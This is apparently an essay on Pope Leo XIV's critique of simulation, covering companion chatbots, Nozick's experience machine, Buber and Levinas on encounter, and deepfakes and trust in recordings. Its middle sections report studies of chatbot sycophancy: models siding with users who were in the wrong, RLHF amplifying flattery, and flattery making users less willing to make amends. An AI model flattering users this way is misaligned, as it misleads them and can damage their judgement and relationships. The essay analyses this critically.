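Leo also had views on the subject long before AI was a Vatican theme. As head of the Augustinian order, he gave a talk to the 2012 synod of bishops, "Mystery as an Antidote to Spectacle". Inside the Vatican's *His past remarks as a priest and bishop reveal a few insights* quotes his claim that mass media largely shape how people imagine faith and ethics. He recommended the Church Fathers, including Augustine, as guides because they had mastered the public communication of their own time (Prevost (2012), *2012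 Speech by Bishop Robert Prevost on the New Evangelization*). Augustine himself complained about spectacle in the *Confessions*, where he recalls weeping at the theatre over sorrows that spectators are meant to grieve over but not relieve.

### Five hard cases

Replacing reality with a simulation is not bad in itself, as flight simulators show. On some training programmes, a simulator replaces the aircraft almost completely, and experienced airline pilots can qualify on a new type before they have flown a real one. This makes passengers safer, because pilots don't have to practise handling an engine fire in the air. The simulator is trustworthy because engineers check it against the aircraft and the pilot will soon have to fly a real one.

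Next, suppose a news site uses AI to translate Leo's speech and labels the result. The translation represents the speech, and readers use it to find out what he said. It replaces a human translator, not the pope, and may well be accurate. The label lets readers know which text to treat with suspicion, and in January Leo asked for AI content to be "clearly marked". The label's benefit is less clear if the site also clones his voice, so that he seems to speak English sentences he never said. Even with a faithful translation and a legible label, the recording would use the authority of his voice for someone else's wording.

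The companion chatbot is the central case, because the user knows it is a machine and nobody is lying. Leo is milder about it in the encyclical than his remarks in Yaoundé would suggest. He grants that artificial words of advice or friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful", but says that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. *The Seduction of Simulation*, a First Things essay on the encyclical, argues that people turn to such companions to protect themselves, not out of pride or a wish for control, an explanation Leo mostly leaves out. In the essay's account, the companion is always sympathetic, will not betray them and never needs a sacrifice, so it seems real enough to satisfy them but cannot hurt them as a real person could.

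If that is right, the problem with the companion is partly its design. An encounter, in the pope's sense, means meeting someone who can surprise us, resist us or make demands on us. A company could imitate this outwardly by building a chatbot that argues with its users and refuses some of their requests. Leo would still object that no person was making the demands, but he would have to base that objection on his argument about inner life rather than his complaint about mirrors.

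A deceptive deepfake is a simpler case. It simulates an event, and it works only because people trust recordings, just as counterfeit notes work only where people trust money. It therefore depends on the reality it falsifies. If fabricated recordings were the norm, people would have less reason to trust any recording, and forgers would find it harder to deceive them.

The last case was in the news when Leo spoke. Donald Trump had called the pope "weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy" after Leo criticized the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to an AFP report carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj TV. On Sunday 12 April, Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself as a saint with a glowing halo, and it was gone by the end of Monday, according to Channels Television. eNCA describes the figure as "seemingly" Jesus and mentions accusations of blasphemy.

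Presumably nobody took the picture of the president with a halo as real. It is closer to a cartoon than to a deepfake, and it barely counts as a simulation under the definition above, because it did not serve as a record of anything. Boorstin's category fits better, since the posting was a real event that produced coverage and outrage. Within days, reports of a papal speech were bringing it up, although the speech does not mention it. The picture could also matter without deceiving anyone, because it offended believers and intensified a quarrel between a president and a pope. A satirist in 1890 could have drawn the same scene, but it would have taken an afternoon and looked like a drawing. If leaders post photographic images like this often enough, people may stop taking such images as a sign that something happened.

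### What is lost if nothing feels different

Would it matter that a friend was simulated if they felt exactly like a real one? The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment for this type of question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

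Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody in the tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines them to a human-made world, with no contact with any deeper reality. Believers will think of God as that deeper reality, but an atheist who wants to understand physics can share the worry.

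If the refusal is sound, we care about something besides how life feels, and a perfect simulation of friendship would lack it. That supports the value judgement in premise 1, that digital substitutes for encounter leave people with less.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. So some of the reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life one already has, rather than from a love of reality. But about half chose to leave a life they enjoyed for one they knew nothing about, and they would have had no reason to do so if only inner experience counted.

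The parallel with chatbots is also loose. People in Nozick's machine have false beliefs about almost everything, whereas the user of a companion app may have none. Nozick also asks about a whole life, while most users spend an hour or so in the evening with a chatbot. Finally, Nozick stipulates that his machine has no side effects, and premises 3 to 6 are entirely about side effects. Someone could therefore accept his argument completely and still have no reason to think that simulation weakens discernment or leads to violence.

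### Objections to the contrast with reality

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual things are real. He holds that a virtual object is a digital object, a pattern of data in a computer, which exists, affects other things and does not depend on anyone imagining it. He also thinks people can live meaningful lives in virtual worlds, because they make real choices and deal with real people there. On this view, it is a mistake to simply oppose the digital to the real.

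Chalmers leaves room for Leo's distinction, though, because he separates whether a thing is real from whether it is a genuine thing of its kind. A virtual calculator is a genuine calculator because it calculates, while a virtual kitten is a real digital object but not a genuine kitten. So Leo can accept that a chatbot is real and deny only that it is a genuine friend. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under ten per cent, and thought the chance for their successors was noticeably higher. If a later system did have an inner life, Leo would need more argument than he has given to call its friendship simulated.

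Another objection is that simulation cannot replace reality in the digital world if that world is already real. Leo himself writes in paragraph 135 of his encyclical that the digital world is "not a parallel or purely virtual world", a phrase he takes from Benedict's 2013 message. *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), a study by the pope's theological advisers, likewise calls digital technology "a real living environment".

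In paragraph 135, Leo argues that what people see online shapes their desires and choices, and so becomes part of their lives. This is compatible with much of it being fake, because fake things have real effects, as a counterfeit note can ruin a shopkeeper. But it means that Leo has to distinguish simulation from reality within digital life, where a video call to a sister abroad is real contact and a chatbot playing the sister is a simulation. In the Yaoundé speech, he describes what happens "within digital environments" as if all of them made encounter superfluous, which is too broad by his own later standard.

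Hawkins raises a deeper problem, which is that there was never an unmediated reality for technology to take away. Human beings have always dealt with the world through words, pictures and rituals, and Christians say that they know God through scripture, sacraments and stories. Hawkins proposes asking whether a medium still exposes people to things that resist them, such as other people's objections, illness and death. This is a good solution because it fits Leo's phrase about circuits that "no longer expose us to reality" without claiming that life was once free of media. But much that has nothing to do with AI also fails this test, including many novels and some sermons.

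A familiar objection is that people have said all this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who fears that writing will weaken memory and give students the appearance of wisdom without the substance. In 1859, the American doctor and essayist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote cheerfully that once we have a few photographic negatives of a thing worth seeing, we no longer need the thing itself: "Pull it down or burn it up, if you please." Boorstin thought that television and publicity had buried Americans in illusions. Yet people kept their memories, and more and more of them visited the Colosseum.

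Some of the fears were partly right, so the record is less reassuring than it sounds. The economist Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) compared Indonesian villages whose broadcast reception differed because of nearby mountains. Villagers with better reception spent more time watching and listening, took part in fewer local groups and reported less trust in others. But Olken found no sign that their villages were governed any worse. That result casts doubt on Leo's quick move from weaker bonds to social breakdown.

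Some of the differences between AI and older media also support Leo's argument, while others weaken it. A generated image, unlike a photograph, doesn't need anything in front of a lens. But a chatbot can answer questions, whereas Socrates complained that a written text can only repeat itself. Leo's encyclical borrows an image from the *Seventh Letter* in which understanding catches like a spark when people rub ideas together in discussion. The letter is attributed to Plato, though scholars dispute this, and the image appears in an argument that no serious person would entrust the deepest matters to writing. Leo quotes it in a written document, so he must think a medium can have the faults Plato saw and still be worth using.

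### When simulation would be the norm

"When simulation becomes the norm" could mean that most of what people encounter is simulated. It could also mean that simulation has become socially normal, so that nobody finds it odd or feels a need to explain it, much like using a calculator today. Researchers have mostly tried to measure how much of the material on the web AI has produced, which is a narrower question than either.

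For text, the estimates vary a great deal:

| Study | Sample | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doležal and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* | New websites, up to mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| Graphite (2025), *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* | 65,000 English articles, 2020 to May 2025 | More than half the text | About 50% of the newest |
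| Ahrefs (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* | 900,000 English pages new in April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team sampled and counted. Ahrefs found that only 2.5% of its pages were written entirely by AI, so almost all the pages in its headline figure mix human and AI writing. Ahrefs counts a page on which someone used AI to tidy a paragraph the same as one written entirely by AI.

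All of these figures depend on software that estimates from a text's style whether AI wrote it. When Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged about 4% of them. The detector missed very few AI articles, but Graphite had generated those itself, and AI text that a person has edited is harder to detect. Graphite and Ahrefs both work in search marketing, where AI-written pages are a commercial concern. Even so, no plausible error rate would make these shares trivial.

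Estimates for images and video are patchier. In spring 2025, the photographer Robert Kneschke counted the labels on Adobe Stock, a large picture library, and found that nearly half of the images were labelled AI-generated. His figure covers one catalogue and depends on contributors labelling honestly. For its *AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing (2025) opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it received, about a fifth, as AI-generated. One account is a very small sample, but it has the advantage of measuring what YouTube showed a viewer rather than what people uploaded.

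For Leo's argument, how much AI-generated content people see matters more than how much is produced, and the two amounts can differ widely. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results. Half the new articles on the web may be AI-generated, but most of those may go almost unread.

Doležal and colleagues also found that as AI text increased, the web's content became more alike in meaning and more cheerful in tone, with no significant fall in factual accuracy. One correlational study can't establish a cause, but the pattern is closer to Leo's fear of a closed and flattering world than to the more common fear of widespread lies.

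The larger difficulty is that the amount of synthetic content doesn't measure the amount of simulation. An AI-written product description counts towards all these totals but simulates nobody of importance. A teenager's nightly conversation with a companion chatbot is a clear simulation, but the totals leave it out because it never appears on the public web. To test premise 2 for persons, researchers would need something like time diaries to estimate how many of the hours people spend seeking advice, company or comfort go to a machine, and how many of those would otherwise have gone to another person. If machines took only a small share of those hours, simulated company would not be the norm, even if AI had written nearly every page on the web.

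## Simulated companions and the loss of encounter

Surveys give some idea of how many people confide in chatbots, but there are no good figures for how many hours they spend doing it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Apps sold as companions, such as Replika, seem to have fewer users than general chatbots. Of the 981 volunteers in the trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial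 Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 71.5% had never used a companion app, while nearly half used ChatGPT at least a few times a week.

Premise 1 is about what these people might be missing. Leo XIV says that digital environments optimize interaction until a real encounter becomes superfluous, and that in them "the otherness of persons in the flesh is neutralized". A month later, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (2026), he spoke more bluntly of the damage done when chatbots "exploit our need for human relationships". He doesn't define encounter or otherness in either speech, but both words have a history in twentieth-century philosophy.

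### Encounter and otherness

The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, in *I and Thou* (1923), distinguished two ways of relating to the world. In an I-It relation, a person observes, uses or classifies something. In an I-Thou relation, a person turns to another with their whole being and the other does the same. Buber called this an encounter and thought nobody could produce one on demand. Someone buying a train ticket normally treats the clerk as an It. Buber didn't object to this, since daily life depends on it, but he worried about people who have no other kind of relation. Leo's phrase about relationships reduced to "functional responses" fairly describes a life made up entirely of I-It relations.

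In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas argues that other people always exceed the idea we have of them. He calls this otherness, meaning that another person is neither a variation on me nor a part in my plans. He says that we meet it in the face, which morally forbids a blow even when it can't physically stop one. Levinas thought Buber had made the relation too mutual, because the other person has a claim on me before I have agreed to anything, and whether or not I get anything back.

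Leo cites neither of them in Yaoundé. Their ideas were familiar in the Vatican, though, since John Paul II credited both in his book *Crossing the Threshold of Hope* (1994).

A partner who never resists may not count as another person, partly because the user would learn only about themselves from its replies. A friend's agreement is worth having because the friend could have disagreed. Such a partner also makes no claims on the user, who therefore cannot let it down, owe it anything or need its forgiveness. Su (2026) reads the encyclical similarly in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*. Citing paragraph 99 among others, she writes that people are embodied, relational and affective, and that nobody can be so without vulnerability, failure and mortality.

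On Levinas's account, what matters in an encounter is the presence of somebody whose needs could conflict with mine. Resistance alone isn't a sufficient test, because a locked door and a chess program also resist. Nor does a person have to contradict anyone, since a newborn has no opinions but still makes demands on others.

Buber's thought is harder to use in support of Leo's argument. He believed that people could stand in an I-Thou relation to a tree or a cat, so the other party need not be human, and someone who talks wholeheartedly to a chatbot might seem to stand in such a relation too. The best reply is probably that developers train a chatbot to suit its users, whereas a tree grows independently of what people want from it.

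### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user. Developers rarely set out to produce it. It can arise from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into a helpful assistant:

1. The model writes two answers to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score for how much people would like it.
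3. They then adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from the original.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized version of step 3, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × score)

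where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Take a user with a false belief and a model that originally agrees with it half the time and corrects it half the time. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections, then with β = 1 the trained model agrees about 73% of the time, and with β = 2 about 88%. If both kinds of answer score the same, training changes nothing. It also changes nothing if the original model always corrected the user, because there would be no agreement to amplify.

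Much therefore depends on how strongly people prefer agreement, and the preference is weaker than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

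The one exception came from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models. When its users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' software judged invalid, the difference rose to 23.4 points. This is roughly the situation of someone who has behaved badly and wants to be told they haven't. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, the difference for such claims was slightly negative, so the preference for flattery is not universal. But even a weak preference can matter, because step 3 amplifies it.

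Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested what happens after training and found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. We hope for the opposite from old friends, who can contradict us because they know us well. The result gives some technical support to Leo's image of a "world of mirrors".

### What flattery does in one conversation

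Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

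The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, who received either a flattering reply or a disapproving one about what they had done. The table gives the difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
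| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Own past quarrel, live chat with an AI | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The effects are smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. In those messages, 75% of the people who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

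Flattery had much the same effect when the researchers told participants that a human had written the reply. This matters for premise 1 because it suggests that the harm comes from the flattery and that a flattering friend would do as much damage. But most people have few friends who flatter them this reliably at any hour.

The experiments had no neutral group, so we can't tell how far the flattering AI made people stubborn and how far the disapproving one made them contrite. In a follow-up with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. They found that discussing a conflict once with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They didn't measure willingness to apologize, so the results are compatible, but the disapproving AI may well have caused some of the effect that Cheng and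 colleagues found.

Flattery also affects opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they came from brief conversations. Participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

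An ordinary GPT-4o, with no instruction to flatter, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a sycophantic chatbot can do than of what a typical one does. When Rathje and colleagues separated flattery into parts, they found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. Participants thought the flattering chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was highly biased, so they were unlikely to correct for the flattery.

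### A quarrel and three confidants

Suppose Odile promised to look after her sister's children on Saturday, cancelled that morning because she was tired, and got a furious reply. That evening she describes the quarrel and asks whether she was wrong.

A flattering chatbot tells Odile that she has a right to rest and that her sister's message was hurtful. Both may be true, but Odile had probably thought of both already, and the reply leaves out her sister's ruined Saturday. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or take their point of view into account.

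A candid chatbot points out that Odile's sister had no time to find anyone else, and suggests an apology for the late notice. Its advice may be as good as a wise friend's, and it is available at midnight and won't repeat the story to her cousins. But it has only Odile's account to go on, so its advice won't reflect that she cancelled twice last year unless she mentions it.

Odile's friend Claire remembers last year. If Claire brings it up, Odile may fall out with her too, and because Odile knows Claire is taking that risk, the remark carries some weight. Claire can also ring the sister, or take the children herself next Saturday. Friends are often poor advisers, and Claire may side with Odile out of loyalty or be too busy to listen. But even when her advice is bad, Claire is a person with her own memory and limited patience, whom Odile has to take into account.

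However, the relationship at risk is Odile's with her sister, and neither Claire nor a chatbot can replace her sister. The most useful question about any confidant is whether Odile calls her sister after they talk. Willingness to make amends is therefore relevant to measure, although Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did.

### Weeks with a chatbot

In paragraph 100 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo fears that people may gradually lose the desire for human bonds. That loss could take years, whereas the main randomized trials lasted three or four weeks.

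The closest evidence for "superfluous" comes from a study of single conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI, then asked them about taking the same problem to someone close to them. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18). Both effects were stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

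The same team then assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise decisions, such as ending a friendship. The flattered group was less satisfied with its real-life social contact than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though it spent no less time with other people. Its members felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of their lower satisfaction.

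This is roughly what we would expect to see early on if Leo were right, because human company would start to disappoint people before they gave it up. We would also see it if the effect were small and went no further. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the comparison was between two kinds of chatbot, so the result is better evidence about flattery than about chatbots in general.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) makes the comparison needed to test Leo's claim. Its 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups.

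This counts against the idea that a few minutes a day with a companion app quickly does serious damage to people's social lives. But a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The trial by Fang and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, was larger and harder to interpret. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text or voice and discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, they became very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could account for both changes.

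People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so people who were getting lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more. The randomly assigned conditions had mixed effects. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who chose their own topics. Voice users were less lonely than text users who chatted for the same amount of time, although this advantage faded with heavy use.

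Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clearer benefits, with chatbot use reducing loneliness even in the short term. But a companion could make someone feel better after a conversation and still harm their social life over the following year. Taken together, the trials provide little evidence that a few minutes a day with a chatbot reduces human contact within a month, but they are a much weaker guide to the effects of spending every evening with one for years.

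### Lonely users, rehearsal and better design

Many chatbot users have nobody to ring. For a housebound widow whose friends have died, the alternative is often silence, so comparing the chatbot with real encounter misses the point. Leo seems to allow for her when he concedes in the encyclical that artificial words of friendship can sometimes help. He could add that loneliness is unpleasant for a reason, since it pushes people to look for company, and that a machine that removes the discomfort may also remove the push. But this argument is less persuasive for someone who can't go out than for a student who has just moved to a new city. The widow's relatives might also visit less once they know she has something to talk to, though that would be their fault.

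The trials don't show that isolated people are at special risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of the flattering AI did not depend on the strength of a person's social network. Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who most wanted to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. But their main measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it can show who is most affected but not whether they are worse off.

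Chatbots might also prepare people for real contact. A shy man could practise telling his father that he is leaving the family business, much as a pilot practises in a simulator. Practice helps only if it resembles the real conversation and he goes on to have that conversation. A flattering chatbot is bad at playing an angry father, and it may also make the real conversation feel less necessary, judging by the people who felt they had already talked enough. A chatbot instructed to argue back could be far more useful, though none of these trials tested whether such practice carries over to real conversations. Leo has no obvious reason to object to such practice, since its purpose is to prepare for an encounter.

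Developers could also treat sycophancy as a fault and fix it. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that lowers the score of agreeing answers just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic, though it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the data on human choices for the kinds of case where people need correcting, and rebalancing it.

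Commercial incentives may favour flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to a flattering adviser. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose users to competitors that don't, which is why Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. But nearly half of the 500 preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, so candid chatbots have a market too.

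If developers succeed, a large part of the harm in these experiments should disappear. Their success would not settle premise 1, and might even make the substitution Leo fears more likely, because people would have a better reason to consult a candid and well-informed chatbot before their friends. Someone who values friends mainly for their advice would lose little by this, but on Levinas's view the loss would be great, because a person getting good advice from a machine is not facing anyone who has a claim on their time.

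## Deepfakes and trust in evidence

The chatbot that advised Odile had only her account of the quarrel. Public disputes often involve a recording as well. If a minister denies taking an envelope of cash, for example, people can watch the footage. Deepfakes threaten this way of settling disputes. They matter for premise 3, that simulation weakens discernment, because even people with good judgement reach wrong conclusions when the evidence is bad.

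*Antiqua et Nova* warns both that people will believe fakes and that they will stop believing genuine recordings. Philosophers have worried mostly about the second danger.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

Most of what we know comes from what other people tell us. We believe them by default, partly because people who keep spreading falsehoods get a reputation as liars or idiots. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings strengthen this arrangement in two ways.

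Recordings correct false testimony after the event. Richard Nixon's aides vouched for his innocence in the Watergate affair until he had to hand over a tape from his office of him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Recordings also discourage false testimony beforehand, because anyone who speaks about a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini thinks this deterrent effect matters more. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had "tapes" of their conversations. No tapes appeared, but many observers trusted Comey more because he must have known that a president might record him, which gave him a strong reason to tell the truth.

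Rini calls this function of recordings an "epistemic backstop". She expects it to fail through repeated public disputes in which a damaging recording comes out, its subject says it is a deepfake, and experts argue for weeks over details such as a blink. After enough of these, people would trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who made it, as they do with a painting. Speakers would then have less reason to be honest, because they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

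She mentions one real case of this kind. In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months, and some opponents said it was a deepfake. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. This is a rare example of doubt about a recording leading to political violence, an outcome Leo XIV reaches only at premise 6.

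The weak point in Rini's account is her historical claim. She suspects that people have lied less about public events since recording became common, but she has no figures for this. If lying was about as common before then, losing the backstop would do less harm than she fears.

### How fakes dilute a recording

Don Fallis, another philosopher, argues that a video carries information about an event because it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Fakes narrow that difference, so every video, including the genuine ones, carries less information.

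A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10,000 officials take bribes, and that somebody leaks real videos of 500 of them doing it. Forgers then release fake bribery videos of some share of the other 9,500. You know only that a bribery video of a particular official exists.

| Share of remaining officials whom forgers target | Guilty officials with a video | Innocent officials with a video | Chance that an official with a video is guilty |
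|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 505 | 90 | 85% |
| 10% | 550 | 900 | 38% |
| 50% | 750 | 4,500 | 14% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the video is no evidence of guilt, because the official's chance of being guilty is still 10%, the same as for all officials. Even a little forgery makes video much weaker evidence here, since honest officials outnumber corrupt ones nine to one and so are most of the targets. Viewers who reason perfectly also lose this evidence, and they are right to be less sure.

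What people believed beforehand now matters much more. If forgers target 10% of honest officials, as before, a cynic who thinks half of all officials are corrupt will be about 85% sure of an official's guilt after seeing a video, while someone who started at 10% will be only 38% sure. Without fakes, the video would have made both of them certain, but now each stays closer to their original belief. This may be the best explanation of how simulated events lead to the social division Leo describes, because it doesn't require anyone except the forgers to be foolish or malicious.

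In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that once deepfakes were cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". We are presumably nowhere near that point. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares recordings with signals between animals, and concludes that deepfakes may well produce more false positives while the threat to knowledge stays negligible. An alarm call can be worth heeding even if some calls are deceptive. How many can be deceptive before the signal stops being useful depends on numbers that nobody has for political video.

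### Did people ever trust the picture alone?

Viewers usually know where a video came from, which the table leaves out. Habgood-Coote (2023) builds his reply to Rini on this in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. He argues that when we learn something from a recording, we rely on a practice of making, editing and publishing recordings, much as someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintain it. Photographs have long been easy to doctor, and newspaper photographs are trustworthy because newspapers punish staff who doctor them. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse but don't change the kind of knowledge we get from recordings.

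His history is the most persuasive part of the paper. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of his customers with ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as Paris Commune revolutionaries committing atrocities, replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards and sold the results as postcards. Film-makers shot some of the naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'".

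Press photographers ended this without any detection device. They gradually made honesty part of their professional identity, as reporters had done shortly before, and "faker" became an insult. The calculation above shows how much such a practice can help. If forgers target 10% of officials, and an editor publishes every genuine video but only one in a hundred fakes, a reader who sees a video in that newspaper can be 98% sure that the official is guilty, compared with 38% without this screening.

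Rini anticipated the comparison with doctored photographs, and replies that moving pictures feel more like reality, so losing faith in them would be a greater shock. She also points out that people who doubt one recording usually ask for another, which forgers with machine-learning software can quickly supply. This second argument still holds, but Habgood-Coote's remark that most deepfakes are "superbly janky" and take skill to produce is out of date, because anyone can now type a sentence and get a plausible clip. His main argument doesn't depend on that remark, since Appert's montages misled a historian in the 1930s.

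The more serious difficulty for Habgood-Coote is that many people see most of their videos in feeds and group chats, which have no editor. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini's and Fallis's predictions, but he too thinks the harm depends heavily on how sophisticated a country's mass media are. Habgood-Coote doesn't deny this, but he thinks distrust of media institutions is the real problem and is often justified. That diagnosis fits Leo's practical conclusion in Yaoundé fairly well, since Leo asked for people of conscience and integrity and didn't mention detection software.

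### How well people spot fakes

Tests of whether people can spot deepfakes usually ask them to sort real items from fabricated ones, so guessing gets about half right. *As good as chance*, a review covering studies up to October 2024, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a margin of error that includes 50%. For still images of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56.1% accuracy across 36 studies, and people did better on real faces than on fakes. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65% in the first review and 62% in the second.

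Some older results were much more encouraging. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that participants recognized 83% of improved fakes of presidential speeches when an actor supplied the voice and 72% when a computer generated it. These results are now outdated because the fakes were made with an earlier generation of tools.

In the latest tests, viewers could still tell real videos from those made with newer AI tools more accurately than by guessing. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and accuracy was 62.5%. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) used three ways of generating video and found 60% accuracy among 87 viewers, who often mistook real clips of natural scenery for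 AI. But results vary a lot with the material. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people recognized only 43% of videos generated from written descriptions as AI-made.

Telling real videos from fake ones with 60% accuracy gives a viewer little protection. In the example where 10% of officials are targeted, suppose a viewer judges 60% of real videos and 60% of fake ones correctly. If this video looks real to them, they should raise their belief in the official's guilt only from 38% to 47%.

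People also often mistake real footage for fake. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 crisis videos. They got 60.3% of the judgements on generated videos right and 71.9% of those on real ones. They called real footage generated in 22.8% of their judgements on it. Viewers may therefore reject real footage of a flood or an air strike even when nobody has forged anything, although these reviewers knew they were looking for fakes and most ordinary viewers aren't.

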